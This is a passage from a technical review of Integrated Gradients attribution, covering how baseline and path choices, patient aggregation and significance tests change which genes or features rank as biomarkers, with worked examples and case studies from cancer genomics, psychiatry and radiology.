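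The alignment may have contributed to this result. A sum of products is largest when the tallest parts of the two signals coincide, so the chosen shift tends to place one spike on top of the other. This reduces the distance between the signals there, which lowers the score. Getnet and colleagues do not compare their baseline numerically with a zero or unaligned baseline, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the heart and how much from the alignment.

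### How much the choice changes the results

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the baseline on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, using the ResNet18 network. Their measure, DiffID, combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to an image in order of their scores, highest first, and records how quickly the network's confidence in the class rises. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly that confidence falls. Each test produces an average confidence, and DiffID is the insertion average minus the deletion average. It is high when the top-scoring pixels are enough to restore the prediction and removing them destroys it.

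IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. Changing only the baseline almost doubled the score.

Such differences can distort comparisons between methods. In their main experiment on the same network, Kim and colleagues gave ordinary IG a black baseline, and it scored 0.159. A variant that gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.312. Ordinary IG reaches 0.304 when it also starts from a blurred image, so most of the variant's advantage may come from its baseline rather than its path.

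DiffID's tests also have to replace removed pixels with something, so DiffID does not settle which baseline is right. Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests with three kinds of replacement values, and the results depended on which kind they used. They also tested an attribution map after erasing everything outside the diseased area. It did not consistently score well, even though it contained no medically irrelevant pixels. They concluded that such tests may show what matters to the classifier, but not whether that is medically meaningful.

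Another experiment found much less sensitivity to the baseline. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people by their electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They computed IG with a baseline of zeros and with a baseline of random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. They report that the ranking of the 19 electrodes by average attribution remained similar. However, the paper describes the comparison inconsistently, since the methods section describes noise but the results section refers to "subject-specific local baselines".

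If the comparison was with noise, the stability is not surprising. Šarčević and Frid had rescaled each electrode's signal to a mean of zero, so the noise varied around zero, the value of the other baseline. They also ignored the sign of each score and averaged over 400 time points per segment, then over many segments and people. This can keep the ranking of 19 electrodes stable even if the scores of individual time points change a lot. The order can change far more easily in a list of 16,335 genes, many with nearly equal scores.

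### Whether any baseline is neutral

Cui and Fan make the strongest case for a single natural baseline. They argue that people and networks both understand an image through its pixel values, for which the implicit reference is zero. They compare this to speed, which people measure relative to the road without saying so.

The comparison can also support the opposite view. Drivers measure speed relative to the road because they want to get somewhere along it, but a sailor may care about speed relative to the water. The shade that a pixel value of zero represents is also a convention. If a hospital inverted all its X-rays and retrained its network on them, a baseline of zeros would represent what used to be white, and the scores could change even though the images contained the same medical information.

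In a linear model, changing the baseline changes only each gene's distance from it, so two analysts who know both baselines can convert one set of scores into the other. In a nonlinear network, no such conversion exists in general, because each baseline gives a different line through the input space, with different gradients along it. Scores measured against a healthy control may reveal an interaction that scores measured against an average tumour miss, or the reverse.

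It therefore makes sense to choose a baseline that suits the question. To learn how a network tells one cancer from another, one can compare a tumour of one type with a baseline from the other. Healthy tissue from the same organ, ideally from the same patient, is more suitable for finding changes that accompany the disease. If several baselines suit the question equally well, computing the scores with each shows which genes' scores depend on the choice.

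An analyst who tries six baselines and then publishes the one that ranks well-known cancer genes highest has used the earlier literature to select the result. Agreement with that literature is therefore no evidence that the method works, and it adds no credibility to the unfamiliar genes on the same list.

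## The path from baseline to input

Different paths from baseline to input can give different scores, even when the baseline is the same. IG moves all features at once and in proportion. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many other paths, mostly to get cleaner scores for photographs.

### How the route divides the output

A path method adds up each partial derivative along the path, weighted by how fast that feature changes. For $F(a, b) = ab$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the straight line gives each gene 1/2, while raising $a$ first gives 0 to $a$ and 1 to $b$. Curved paths of the form $(\alpha, \alpha^k)$ give $1/(k+1)$ to $a$ and the rest to $b$, so $k = 3$ gives 1/4 and 3/4. All these pairs add up to 1, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

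The path matters here because the genes interact. For a smooth function $F$ of two genes, the scores for $a$ from two paths differ by the integral of $\partial^2 F / \partial a\, \partial b$ over the area between the paths, provided neither gene reverses direction along either path. This integral is zero if $F$ is the sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$. The logit of the earlier model $\sigma(2a + b - 3)$ is such a sum, so with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$, every path gives 4 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. On the probability, IG gives 0.667 for $a$ and 0.167 for $b$, moving $a$ first gives 0.684 and 0.150, and moving $b$ first gives 0.762 and 0.072.

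### Points that no patient could occupy

Some points on the straight line may describe patients who could not exist. Suppose $m$ is 1 if a tumour has a certain mutation and 0 if it does not, $g$ is the activity of a gene, and a network has learned the function

$$F(m, g) = m + 8m(1 - m)g .$$

For every real patient, the second term is zero, so the output is $m$ and the gene has no effect. But the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes through tumours with half a mutation, where the gene has a large effect. IG therefore gives the gene a score of 4/3 and the mutation a score of −1/3. A path that changes the mutation in one jump and then the gene would give the mutation 1 and the gene 0. Training cannot correct the second term, because it doesn't change the output for any training sample.

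The problem is less obvious for gene expression because it varies continuously. If the samples formed a single elliptical cloud, a line from its centre to any sample would stay inside the cloud. But if each of 33 cancers forms its own cluster, the overall average may lie in a gap between clusters, and so may much of the line from that average to a sample.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, studied such lines in image classifiers. Very close to a point on the line, they could find images with very high predictions and others with very low ones, so the gradient there must be large. In one example, the output hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, but the gradient stayed large, and most of it pointed across the line instead of along it.

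As in the flat stretches described earlier, large positive and negative contributions can then cancel in the total but remain in the scores of individual pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tended to resemble each other, so these contributions accumulated rather than averaging out.

These scores describe the function correctly, but they are noise if the goal is to explain only its behaviour on realistic inputs rather than on all inputs.

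### A gradient spike in a network with known logic

In a trained network, it is hard to tell a misleading score from a surprising but correct one. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, and they found no errors in tests on millions of molecules. They therefore knew which atoms should score highest.

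IG did better than the other methods tested, but it still failed on some motifs. For one motif, Pattern 4, it ranked at least one irrelevant atom above a relevant one in about 15% of cases.

The networks represent each atom by a list of zeros with a 1 in the position for its element and another 1 in the position for its number of hydrogens. Bonds have similar lists. With a baseline of zeros, the straight line multiplies every 1 by $\alpha$, so halfway along, each carbon atom has a 0.5 in the position for carbon, a value that no real atom has.

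Matuszek and colleagues trace one failure on Pattern 4 in detail. A nitrogen in the molecule has four carbon neighbours, one of which lies outside the motif. One unit in the network checks whether a nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours:

1. Each carbon sends the nitrogen a message, which is the product of a value for the carbon, a value for the nitrogen and a value for the bond. On the line, each of these is $\alpha$, so the message is $\alpha^3$.
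2. The unit adds up the four messages and subtracts 3, giving $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$. This is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91.
3. Beyond that point, a small increase in the irrelevant carbon's value raises the unit's value. Three further units pass the increase on to the output, once $\alpha$ is high enough to activate them too.

The gradient for the irrelevant carbon rises sharply at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaks near 0.98. This short spike is enough to give the carbon a higher score than two atoms of the motif.

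Removing that carbon completely leaves the prediction unchanged, because the network has a separate circuit for nitrogens with only three carbon neighbours. But with a fraction of the carbon present, the prediction drops to 0, probably because a fraction is enough to switch off the circuit for three neighbours but too little to switch on the circuit for four. As with the half mutation, the network's behaviour on impossible inputs determines the score.

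The same problem limits the value of implementation invariance. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks for another motif that make identical predictions on real molecules. IG ranked the atoms perfectly for one network, but for the other, which contains redundant computations, it spread the scores over neighbouring atoms. The axiom does not apply because the two networks give different outputs for fractional atoms. All these networks are artificial, so it is unknown how often trained ones behave this way.

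### When scores jump

A slight change to the input shifts the whole line and can greatly change the scores. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example $F(a, b) = |a - b|$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. For the input $(1, 1.01)$, $b$ is larger than $a$ all along the line, so the gradient is −1 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and the scores are −1 and 1.01. For the input $(1, 0.99)$, the signs reverse and the scores are 1 and −0.99. The output is 0.01 in both cases. If $a$ and $b$ were two measurements of nearly the same thing, measurement error alone could determine which one appears to raise the risk.

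As noted earlier, such jumps need an abrupt change in the gradient. Lundstrom and colleagues give a formula for the limit: if the derivative for feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature's values span a range of $R$, then moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the feature's score by at most

$$\left(M + \frac{RL}{2}\right) d .$$

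The first term comes from the change in the feature's distance from its baseline, and the second from the change in the gradients. At position $\alpha$, the old and new lines are $\alpha d$ apart, so their gradients differ by at most $L\alpha d$, which averages $Ld/2$ along the path.

For gene $a$ in the model $\sigma(2a + b - 3)$, with values between 0 and 2, $M$ is 0.5 and $L$ is about 0.48. Moving the input by 0.1 therefore changes the score of $a$ by less than 0.1. A ReLU network has no finite $L$, so the theorem does not apply to it. Smooth deep networks have a finite $L$, but it is usually too hard to compute.

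### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to avoid steep regions by using the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, their method, Guided IG, computes the gradient and looks at the pixels that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only the 10% of these with the smallest absolute derivatives towards the input. Pixels to which the network is very sensitive at the start therefore tend to move late.

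Along the path, a pixel's value never moves away from its value in the input. The method satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it also preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal derivatives and so change together. They leave open whether it satisfies additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models.

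Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, as a small example shows. For $ab$ between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the two derivatives stay equal, so both features move together and each scores 1/2. For $2a$, $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 0. Linearity would therefore require $a$ to score 2.5 and $b$ to score 0.5 for the sum $ab + 2a$. But $b$ has the smaller derivative in the sum, so it moves first, while $a$ is still 0. As a result, $b$ scores 0 and $a$ scores 3. The average of several networks' Guided IG scores can therefore differ from the Guided IG scores for their average output.

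Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores from Guided IG and IG separated an object's pixels, as marked by people, from the background, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the Inception network and photographs from ImageNet, Guided IG reached 0.712 and IG 0.655. But with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retina images, Guided IG reached only 0.619, far below IG's 0.833. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised Guided IG's result to 0.863.

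An edge detector, which does not use the network, scored 0.610 on the same ImageNet test and beat IG on a second set of photographs, 0.606 to 0.557. A high score can therefore come from properties of the picture that have little to do with the model.

### Blur IG

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so the photograph alone determines the path. The method uses Gaussian blur because, by a theorem in image processing, it is the only way of smoothing a picture that is symmetric, varies continuously with the amount of blur, gives the same result in two steps as in one larger step, and satisfies a condition called causality, which prevents smoothing from creating new structure.

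The theorem singles out a way of blurring, but doesn't show that an explanation should use blurring. The paper also relies on the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and affine scale invariance, but Lundstrom and colleagues refuted that claim with a counterexample.

Blur IG keeps completeness, sensitivity (b), linearity and implementation invariance. It can violate symmetry preservation, because two pixels that are equally bright in the photograph and in the blurred copy can differ at intermediate levels of blur if their surroundings differ. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' comparison, Blur IG did slightly better than IG on two of three ImageNet networks and slightly worse on the third.

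### Paths through realistic data

If unrealistic points on the path cause the trouble, an autoencoder trained on real samples can keep the path approximately among realistic ones. Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which Jha's team used for RNA splicing, draws a straight line between the compressed codes of the baseline and the input, then decodes each point on the line back into data. Manifold Integrated Gradients replaces the line with a geodesic, the shortest curve when distances account for the shape of the data. The autoencoder's training data therefore affect the scores, even when the classifier is fixed.

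The decoded path starts at a reconstruction of the baseline and ends at a reconstruction of the input. Unless the method adds steps connecting these to the real baseline and input, the scores add up to slightly more or less than the change in the classifier's output between the two. Symmetry can also fail, because the autoencoder may treat two features differently even when the classifier treats them alike.

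Kim and colleagues compared both methods with IG on photographs, using DiffID, the combined insertion and deletion measure described earlier. The results for ResNet18, in which the last three rows involve other paths, show almost no benefit from the autoencoder:

| Method | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.187 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.174 |
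| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

This may be because photographs are hard to generate, or because a realistic path does not in itself raise the DiffID score. Autoencoders might work better on tumour samples, but these numbers are not enough to tell.

### Spectral IG

The best method on ImageNet in the table is Kim and colleagues' own, Spectral IG. It treats the difference between photograph and baseline as a grid of numbers and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns:

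$$x - x' = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0 .$$

Patterns with large $s_i$ usually hold coarse shapes, and those with small $s_i$ hold fine texture. The path introduces the patterns with large $s_i$ first. With the standard setting, the largest pattern grows from nothing to full strength between $\alpha = 0$ and 0.4, a pattern half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest ones between about 0.6 and 1. Another setting makes all the patterns grow together, which reproduces the straight-line path.

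Adding the largest patterns first gives the closest possible approximation to the final image for a given number of patterns. Kim and colleagues stress that this does not make the scores more faithful to the network, and they regard faithfulness as a question for experiments.

The method satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It also satisfies linearity, because the path does not depend on the model. Kim and colleagues prove a form of symmetry for rotations by 90° and reflections of the whole image, whereas the original axiom concerns any two interchangeable features. For example, suppose the differences between the input and the baseline in a two-by-two image are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The two top pixels follow different routes, so they can get different scores even if the network treats them alike. The last pixel's difference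 rises to about 0.4 along the path and returns to 0, so that pixel can get a score even though its input and baseline values are the same.

Spectral IG took 16% longer than IG and did better on DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network. In a small trial on text, it performed nearly as well as IG only with settings that made the two paths similar. For gene expression, it gives the same scores as IG, because one patient's profile is a single row of numbers, which has only one pattern, so Spectral IG follows the straight line. Arranging the genes in a grid would change this, but the scores would then depend on an arbitrary arrangement.

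### Entropy-Regularized IG

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change what happens at each step. They take the change in output over the step and divide it among all features, giving feature $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's derivative and $\tau$ is a number that the analyst chooses. A large $\tau$ makes the shares nearly equal, which prevents a sudden spike in one derivative from dominating the result.

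The shares add up to 1, so the method satisfies completeness. But it violates sensitivity (b), because $e^0 = 1$ and so even a feature that the model ignores gets a share. For $F(a, b) = a$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, input $(1, 1)$ and the recommended $\tau = 3$, the scores are 0.58 for $a$ and 0.42 for $b$. If a thousand genes had derivatives of 0.1 or less, the most important one would score at most 0.3% more than a gene with no influence. One could not then tell from a nonzero score whether the model uses a gene. The method also violates linearity, because the shares are not proportional to the derivatives.

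Squaring the derivatives also removes their signs. If a tumour's risk score rises steadily along the line, a gene that lowers the risk gets a positive score, just like one that raises it. Myana and colleagues tested a variant that restores the signs. It matched object outlines better but did worse on insertion and deletion tests and was less stable.

They measured stability by adding small random changes to images and recording the largest change in the scores. For ResNet101 this was 0.69 with IG and 0.00009 with their method, a factor of about 8,000. Much of that difference arises because their method spreads the output thinly over all pixels, and small scores can only change by small amounts. On a measure that adjusts for the size of the scores, the figure fell from 30 to 1. A method that always gave every pixel an equal share would also be extremely stable, but it would be useless because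 it couldn't show which pixels matter.

The rankings improved less. In an insertion test on ResNet101, the new method scored 0.489 and IG 0.395, but an earlier method that uses squared gradients without the exponential scored 0.492. In a related test that restores pixels to a blurred image, IG scored higher than the new method, 0.684 to 0.661.

### What insertion and deletion tests measure

Most of the evidence for these paths comes from insertion and deletion tests, which use unnatural inputs, much as IG does. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may drop only because the altered photograph is unlike the model's training data. A method that scatters its top-ranked pixels widely could therefore do well on deletion tests.

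Kim and colleagues argue that taking the difference between the two tests cancels such distortions. This works only if the distortions affect both tests equally, which is doubtful because one test starts from an almost empty image and the other from an intact one. With gene expression, a deletion test might set a hundred genes to their average values but leave the genes that normally rise and fall with them unchanged, producing a combination of values that no tumour has.

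One alternative is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and train a new network on what remains, so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they removed the half of the pixels that Spectral IG scored highest, the new network's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method they tried. But this test measures how much information about the class remains in the images, and the new network may use that information differently from the network the scores were meant to explain.

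Even a perfect test of this kind would not show whether a path finds biological markers more reliably. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the samples of a certain cancer, and its way of storing tissue raised the measured activity of one gene. A network could learn to recognise the cancer by that gene. The better an attribution method describes the network, the higher it will rank the gene, and the better it will do on insertion and deletion. A less accurate method might rank the gene lower and, by luck, produce a more useful list of markers. To compare paths as tools for finding markers, researchers need data in which the relevant genes are known, so that they can count how many of them each path ranks near the top.

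## From individual scores to a list of markers

IG gives a gene a separate score for each patient, but a biomarker has to work across a population. Analysts therefore combine the scores of many patients into one number per gene, rank the genes and keep the highest-ranked ones. The axioms do not cover these steps, and different reasonable ways of doing them can put different genes first.

### Combining patients

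Suppose IG gives these scores to three genes in three patients with the same disease:

| | Gene $a$ | Gene $b$ | Gene $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Patient 2 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Patient 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The signed average puts gene $b$ last, because its large scores in patients 1 and 2 mostly cancel. The absolute average puts it first.

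Signed averages preserve completeness, meaning that their sum over all genes equals the average change in the model's output. They favour genes that shift the prediction in the same direction in most patients, which suits a marker that should be consistently high or low in the disease. Averages of absolute values favour genes on which the model relies heavily in either direction, including those whose effect depends on other genes.

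Noise inflates the average of absolute scores. If a gene's scores follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $s$, its signed average over $n$ patients shrinks roughly as $s/\sqrt{n}$, but the average of its absolute scores settles at about $0.8s$. A noisy gene can therefore stay near the top of a ranking by absolute score however many patients the analyst adds.

The ranking also depends on which patients are included. The scores of patient 2 add up to zero, so the network's output for this patient is the same as for the baseline. If the baseline represents healthy people, the network has probably missed the disease. Some analysts leave out such cases. Nelson, for example, averages only over samples that the model classified correctly. Without patient 2, the signed average of gene $b$ rises to 0.35, and the gene moves from last place to first. Leaving out misclassified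 patients tends to remove those in whom a gene pushed the output away from the correct class, which makes the gene look more consistent than it is.

An analyst can also normalise each patient's scores by dividing them by the sum of their absolute values. In the table this changes only patient 3, whose scores become four times as large. The absolute averages are then 0.43 for gene $a$ and 0.40 for gene $b$, so $a$ ranks first. Normalising stops a few patients with large changes in output from dominating the list, but it gives equal weight to patients whose output barely changed.

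In a linear model, a gene's score is $w(x - x')$, so the meaning of its signed average depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average of all samples, every gene's signed average over the whole dataset is exactly zero, so one has to average within a class. If the baseline is the average of healthy controls, a gene's signed average over patients is its weight times the difference between its patient and control averages.

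With many classes, one can average a gene's scores over all samples, or within each class first and then across classes. In the TCGA data described earlier, the rarest of 33 cancers had 36 of 9,680 samples. A gene that scores 1 in that cancer and 0 elsewhere averages 0.004 over all samples, so it ranks below a gene that scores 0.01 in every sample. Averaging within classes first raises its score to 0.03. This ranks markers of rare cancers higher, but an average over only 36 samples is less reliable.

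The list also depends on which genes the network receives. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* used RNA from blood to identify types of cancer and ranked genes by normalised absolute scores within each class. Replacing the 4,000 most variable genes with a panel of 622 selected genes raised accuracy from 80.7% to 92.0% and changed which genes ranked highest.

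### What a p-value on attributions tests

A rule such as "keep the top 1%" always returns a list, so some studies add a significance test.

In *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022) used 13,461 samples to train networks that distinguish tumours from normal tissue. One network used the expression of 19,657 protein-coding genes and classified 98.6% of test samples correctly. The baseline was the median of the normal samples, computed in an autoencoder's compressed code. They used a one-sided t-test to compare each gene's scores in tumours with its scores in a random mixture of tumours and normal samples.

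Testing 19,657 genes at a threshold of 0.05 would produce nearly a thousand false positives if no gene differed. Jha and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected genes. They also kept only genes that scored above the "knee", the point where the curve of sorted scores flattens out after a few extreme values. This left 1,768 genes with high median scores across tumour types.

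The p-value tests whether a gene's scores are higher on average in tumours than in the mixture, not whether the gene matters much to the network. In a linear model, the scores are the expression values shifted by a constant and multiplied by the weight $w$. Neither operation changes the result of a t-test, except that a negative weight reverses its direction. The test therefore gives the same p-value whether the weight is 5 or 0.0001, and amounts to a test of the gene's expression. In a deep network the gradients vary between samples, so testing the scores is less closely equivalent to testing expression.

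Large samples make even tiny differences statistically significant. With 5,000 samples in each group, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.0000003. So the knee has to exclude the genes with small scores, but its error rate is unknown. The test also treats the trained network as fixed, so it ignores how much the scores would change if the network were retrained.

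The test also cannot distinguish cancer from other differences between the groups. Most of the tumours came from TCGA, and many of the normal samples came from another project, GTEx. Jha and colleagues recognised that the network might learn to tell the projects apart, so they added 12 smaller datasets and adjusted each tissue's averages to match across datasets. A different correction method gave similar attributions, with a correlation of 0.90.

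When researchers compare scores between groups of patients, the scores should all explain the same output. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, studied 169 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither, using light sensors on the head to track blood oxygen in the brain. They averaged the signed scores over time for each of 22 channels and compared the averages between groups. Their method explains the logit of a class of interest, such as the predicted class. If they used each person's predicted class, the tests compared scores for different outputs, and those scores can differ even when the signals are the same.

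Wang and colleagues report that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, distinguished all three pairs of groups, but the significant channel over that region was different for each pair (21, 20 and 17). They describe the results as correlational.

### Shuffled labels and knockoffs

Another approach is to measure how high scores get when there is nothing to find. Tripathy, Frohock and colleagues (2025), in *Effective integration of multi-omics with prior knowledge to identify biomarkers*, shuffled the diagnoses of their training samples 300 times and retrained the network each time. For any threshold $d$, they estimated the false discovery rate as

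$$\mathrm{FDR}(d) = \pi_0 \times \frac{\text{average number of scores above } d \text{ with shuffled labels}}{\text{number of scores above } d \text{ with real labels}} .$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the assumed share of uninformative features, which they set to 0.97. If 100 scores exceed the threshold with real labels and an average of 5 exceed it with shuffled labels, the estimate is 4.9%, just under their limit of 5%.

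Shuffling the labels allows a comparison with networks that had no real association to learn, but their scores may differ in scale from the real network's. By completeness, if a network's output stays close to its baseline value, its scores sum to nearly zero. If shuffling makes the outputs less confident, the threshold may therefore be too low, and even genes that matter little to the real network could pass.

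Knockoffs provide a stronger guarantee. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a gene's measurements, generated without using the diagnosis. It must be correlated with the other genes just as the original is, so that swapping the two would not change the statistical pattern of the inputs. The analyst trains the network on genes and knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its gene. If a gene carries no information about the diagnosis beyond what the other genes carry, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

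The negative differences can therefore be used to estimate how many of the positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 40 genes score higher than their knockoffs by at least a margin $t$, and 3 knockoffs score higher than their genes by at least $t$. The estimated false discovery rate is $(3 + 1)/40 = 10\%$. Adding 1 makes the guarantee hold for small numbers. The analyst chooses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate at or below the desired rate.

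The guarantee holds for any importance measure that treats genes and knockoffs alike, so absolute IG scores averaged over patients would qualify if the baseline rule also treats them alike. *DeepPINK* (2018) builds the competition between each feature and its knockoff into the network. *GRIP2* (2026) compares its knockoff method with DeepPINK and with attribution scores from trained models.

*Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) identifies generating valid knockoffs and choosing an importance measure as the two main difficulties in practice. Generating valid knockoffs requires a good model of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to obtain for thousands of genes from a few hundred patients. Knockoffs also test only association, so a gene can pass because of how a laboratory handled the samples.

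Even this paper relied on plausibility to judge its results on real data. The features it selected for predicting cancer in the UK Biobank, a large health study, included daily cigarettes and wine intake. The paper notes that the true features are unknown, but that the selected ones make sense and some agree with earlier literature.

### Four applications

The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues already included a medical example, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. With a black baseline, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The scores were positive around the edges of these spots and negative inside, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

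The negative scores inside a lesion mean that brightening those pixels from black to their actual values lowered the output. A network that uses dark spots as a sign of disease could produce this pattern, so the scores don't necessarily mean that the inside of a lesion counts as evidence of health. The example explained one photograph and was validated by the visual match with lesions, so it was not a claim about a population.

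In *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia*, Chan, Yew and colleagues (2023) studied 417 brain scans from four sites. The inputs were the 34,716 pairwise correlations between the activity of 264 brain regions. They used the average of healthy controls as the baseline, averaged absolute scores over patients and then over 50 trained networks, and displayed the top 1%. Their main model was right for 75% of people, whereas always answering "healthy" would be right for 60%.

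The connection between the transverse temporal gyrus, which processes sound, and the paracentral lobule, which helps control the legs, stood out at every site. The connection between the uncus and the fusiform gyrus ranked high in the pooled data, but mainly because of one site, UCLA. UCLA supplied 41% of the scans but only 50 of the 168 patients whose scores were averaged, so its influence probably came largely through training.

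Finding the same connection with networks trained separately at four sites is better evidence of an association than a high score in pooled data. The association could still come from something that patients at all four sites share, such as medication. Most of the other validation came from earlier literature. Chan and colleagues also compared the ten highest-ranked connections with symptom scores and found a correlation of −0.70 for one of them. Only one site, with 20 patients, had symptom scores, and they call this result a proof of concept.

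Tripathy and colleagues looked for markers of Alzheimer's disease in RNA and protein measurements from the brains of 623 deceased people. They trained graph neural networks, which receive the measurements along with a map of known relationships between genes. The baseline was the average of the control samples in the training data. They ranked genes by the share of correctly classified samples in which each gene passed the shuffled-label threshold, averaged over two cohorts. MDK came first with 84%, followed by APP with 67%.

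The RNA networks were also accurate on the second cohort, averaging 84% in one brain region, compared with 78% in the original data. This supports the networks' predictions but doesn't test any particular gene on the list.

Nelson trained a network on 8,000 stool samples, half from people with inflammatory bowel disease, and reached about 93% accuracy on validation data. The IG baseline sets each species' abundance to zero but keeps the part of the input that identifies the species. The signed IG scores differed from the network's attention weights, which are never negative and are a common alternative for ranking species. The two species with the most attention, *Staphylococcus epidermidis* and *Collinsella massiliensis*, were among those that IG scored as the strongest evidence of health.

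These rankings have no external validation. Nelson computed scores for 7,382 samples, nearly the whole dataset, so many of them must have come from the training data. *S. epidermidis* lives mainly on skin, and its apparent link to health could reflect how particular studies collected their samples. Nelson recommends testing on entire studies excluded from training, and says the scores do not establish biological causes.

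### Agreement with published biology

Researchers often validate such lists with enrichment analysis, which checks whether the top genes belong to known categories more often than chance would predict. Suppose 500 of 20,000 genes have known links to cancer and a list contains 200 genes. A random list would include 5 of the linked genes on average. If the actual list includes 15, the probability of finding at least that many by chance is about 0.0002.

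The result depends on which genes could have reached the list. If the network had received only 2,000 genes, including all 500 with known links, a random list of 200 would contain 50 of them on average. Finding 15 would then mean that the method had selected fewer known cancer genes than chance would. The calculation also treats genes as independent draws. If the expression of ten genes in one category rises and falls together, a network that uses one of them is likely to use several, and the same signal can be counted several times.

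Gene set enrichment analysis, which Jha and colleagues and Tripathy and colleagues both used, needs no cutoff. The method goes down the full ranking, raising a running total for each gene in the category and lowering it for each gene outside. A large peak means the category's genes cluster near one end of the ranking. The result therefore depends less on the length of the list, but the method cannot correct for a biased choice of input genes.

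That problem affects the Alzheimer's study. Tripathy and colleagues report that nine of their top 20 genes were already well known in Alzheimer's research. But they had built the networks' inputs from biological categories enriched for genes with a high Alzheimer's risk score. If 45% of the input genes were equally well known, a random choice of 20 would also contain nine on average. Genes in several categories also had several chances to count as informative, which may favour the most heavily studied genes.

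Deciding what is already known is also difficult. The paper describes the other 11 genes as not previously linked to the disease in published studies. One of these genes is GFAP, but researchers had already been studying its protein in blood as a marker of Alzheimer's disease for several years.

Jha and colleagues found that most known cancer genes had scores near zero, and that fewer than 2% of the high-scoring genes carried a cancer-driving mutation in any TCGA sample. They concluded that the high-scoring genes reflect a different aspect of cancer, especially changes in how cells process RNA. This is plausible, since a mutation can activate a cancer gene without changing its expression. But if researchers treat agreement with known cancer genes as support for the method and disagreement as a discovery, neither result can show that the method failed.

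Jha and colleagues also found that the high-scoring genes had changed less during evolution than genes with scores near zero, and suggested that the high-scoring genes have essential functions. However, genes active in most tissues tend to change slowly anyway, and a network trained to find signals common to many cancers may rely on them more. They leave open whether the changes in expression cause cancer or result from it. The earlier A1CF study went beyond checking the literature by using evidence from mice without the gene, which did not depend on the network.

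### Agreement with radiologists

For medical images, researchers check attributions against expert markings instead of published biology. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods, including IG, with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how well radiologists agree.

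All seven methods matched the reference outlines significantly less well than the second group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's internal layers, did best, but it fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the average overlap was 24% below the human benchmark.

A map can match the outlines poorly and still describe the network correctly, as with the doctors' markings that Geiger and colleagues used. *MedicalPatchNet* gives the example of an enlarged heart, where a radiologist outlines the whole heart but an attribution method may highlight only the edges that the network uses to judge its size.

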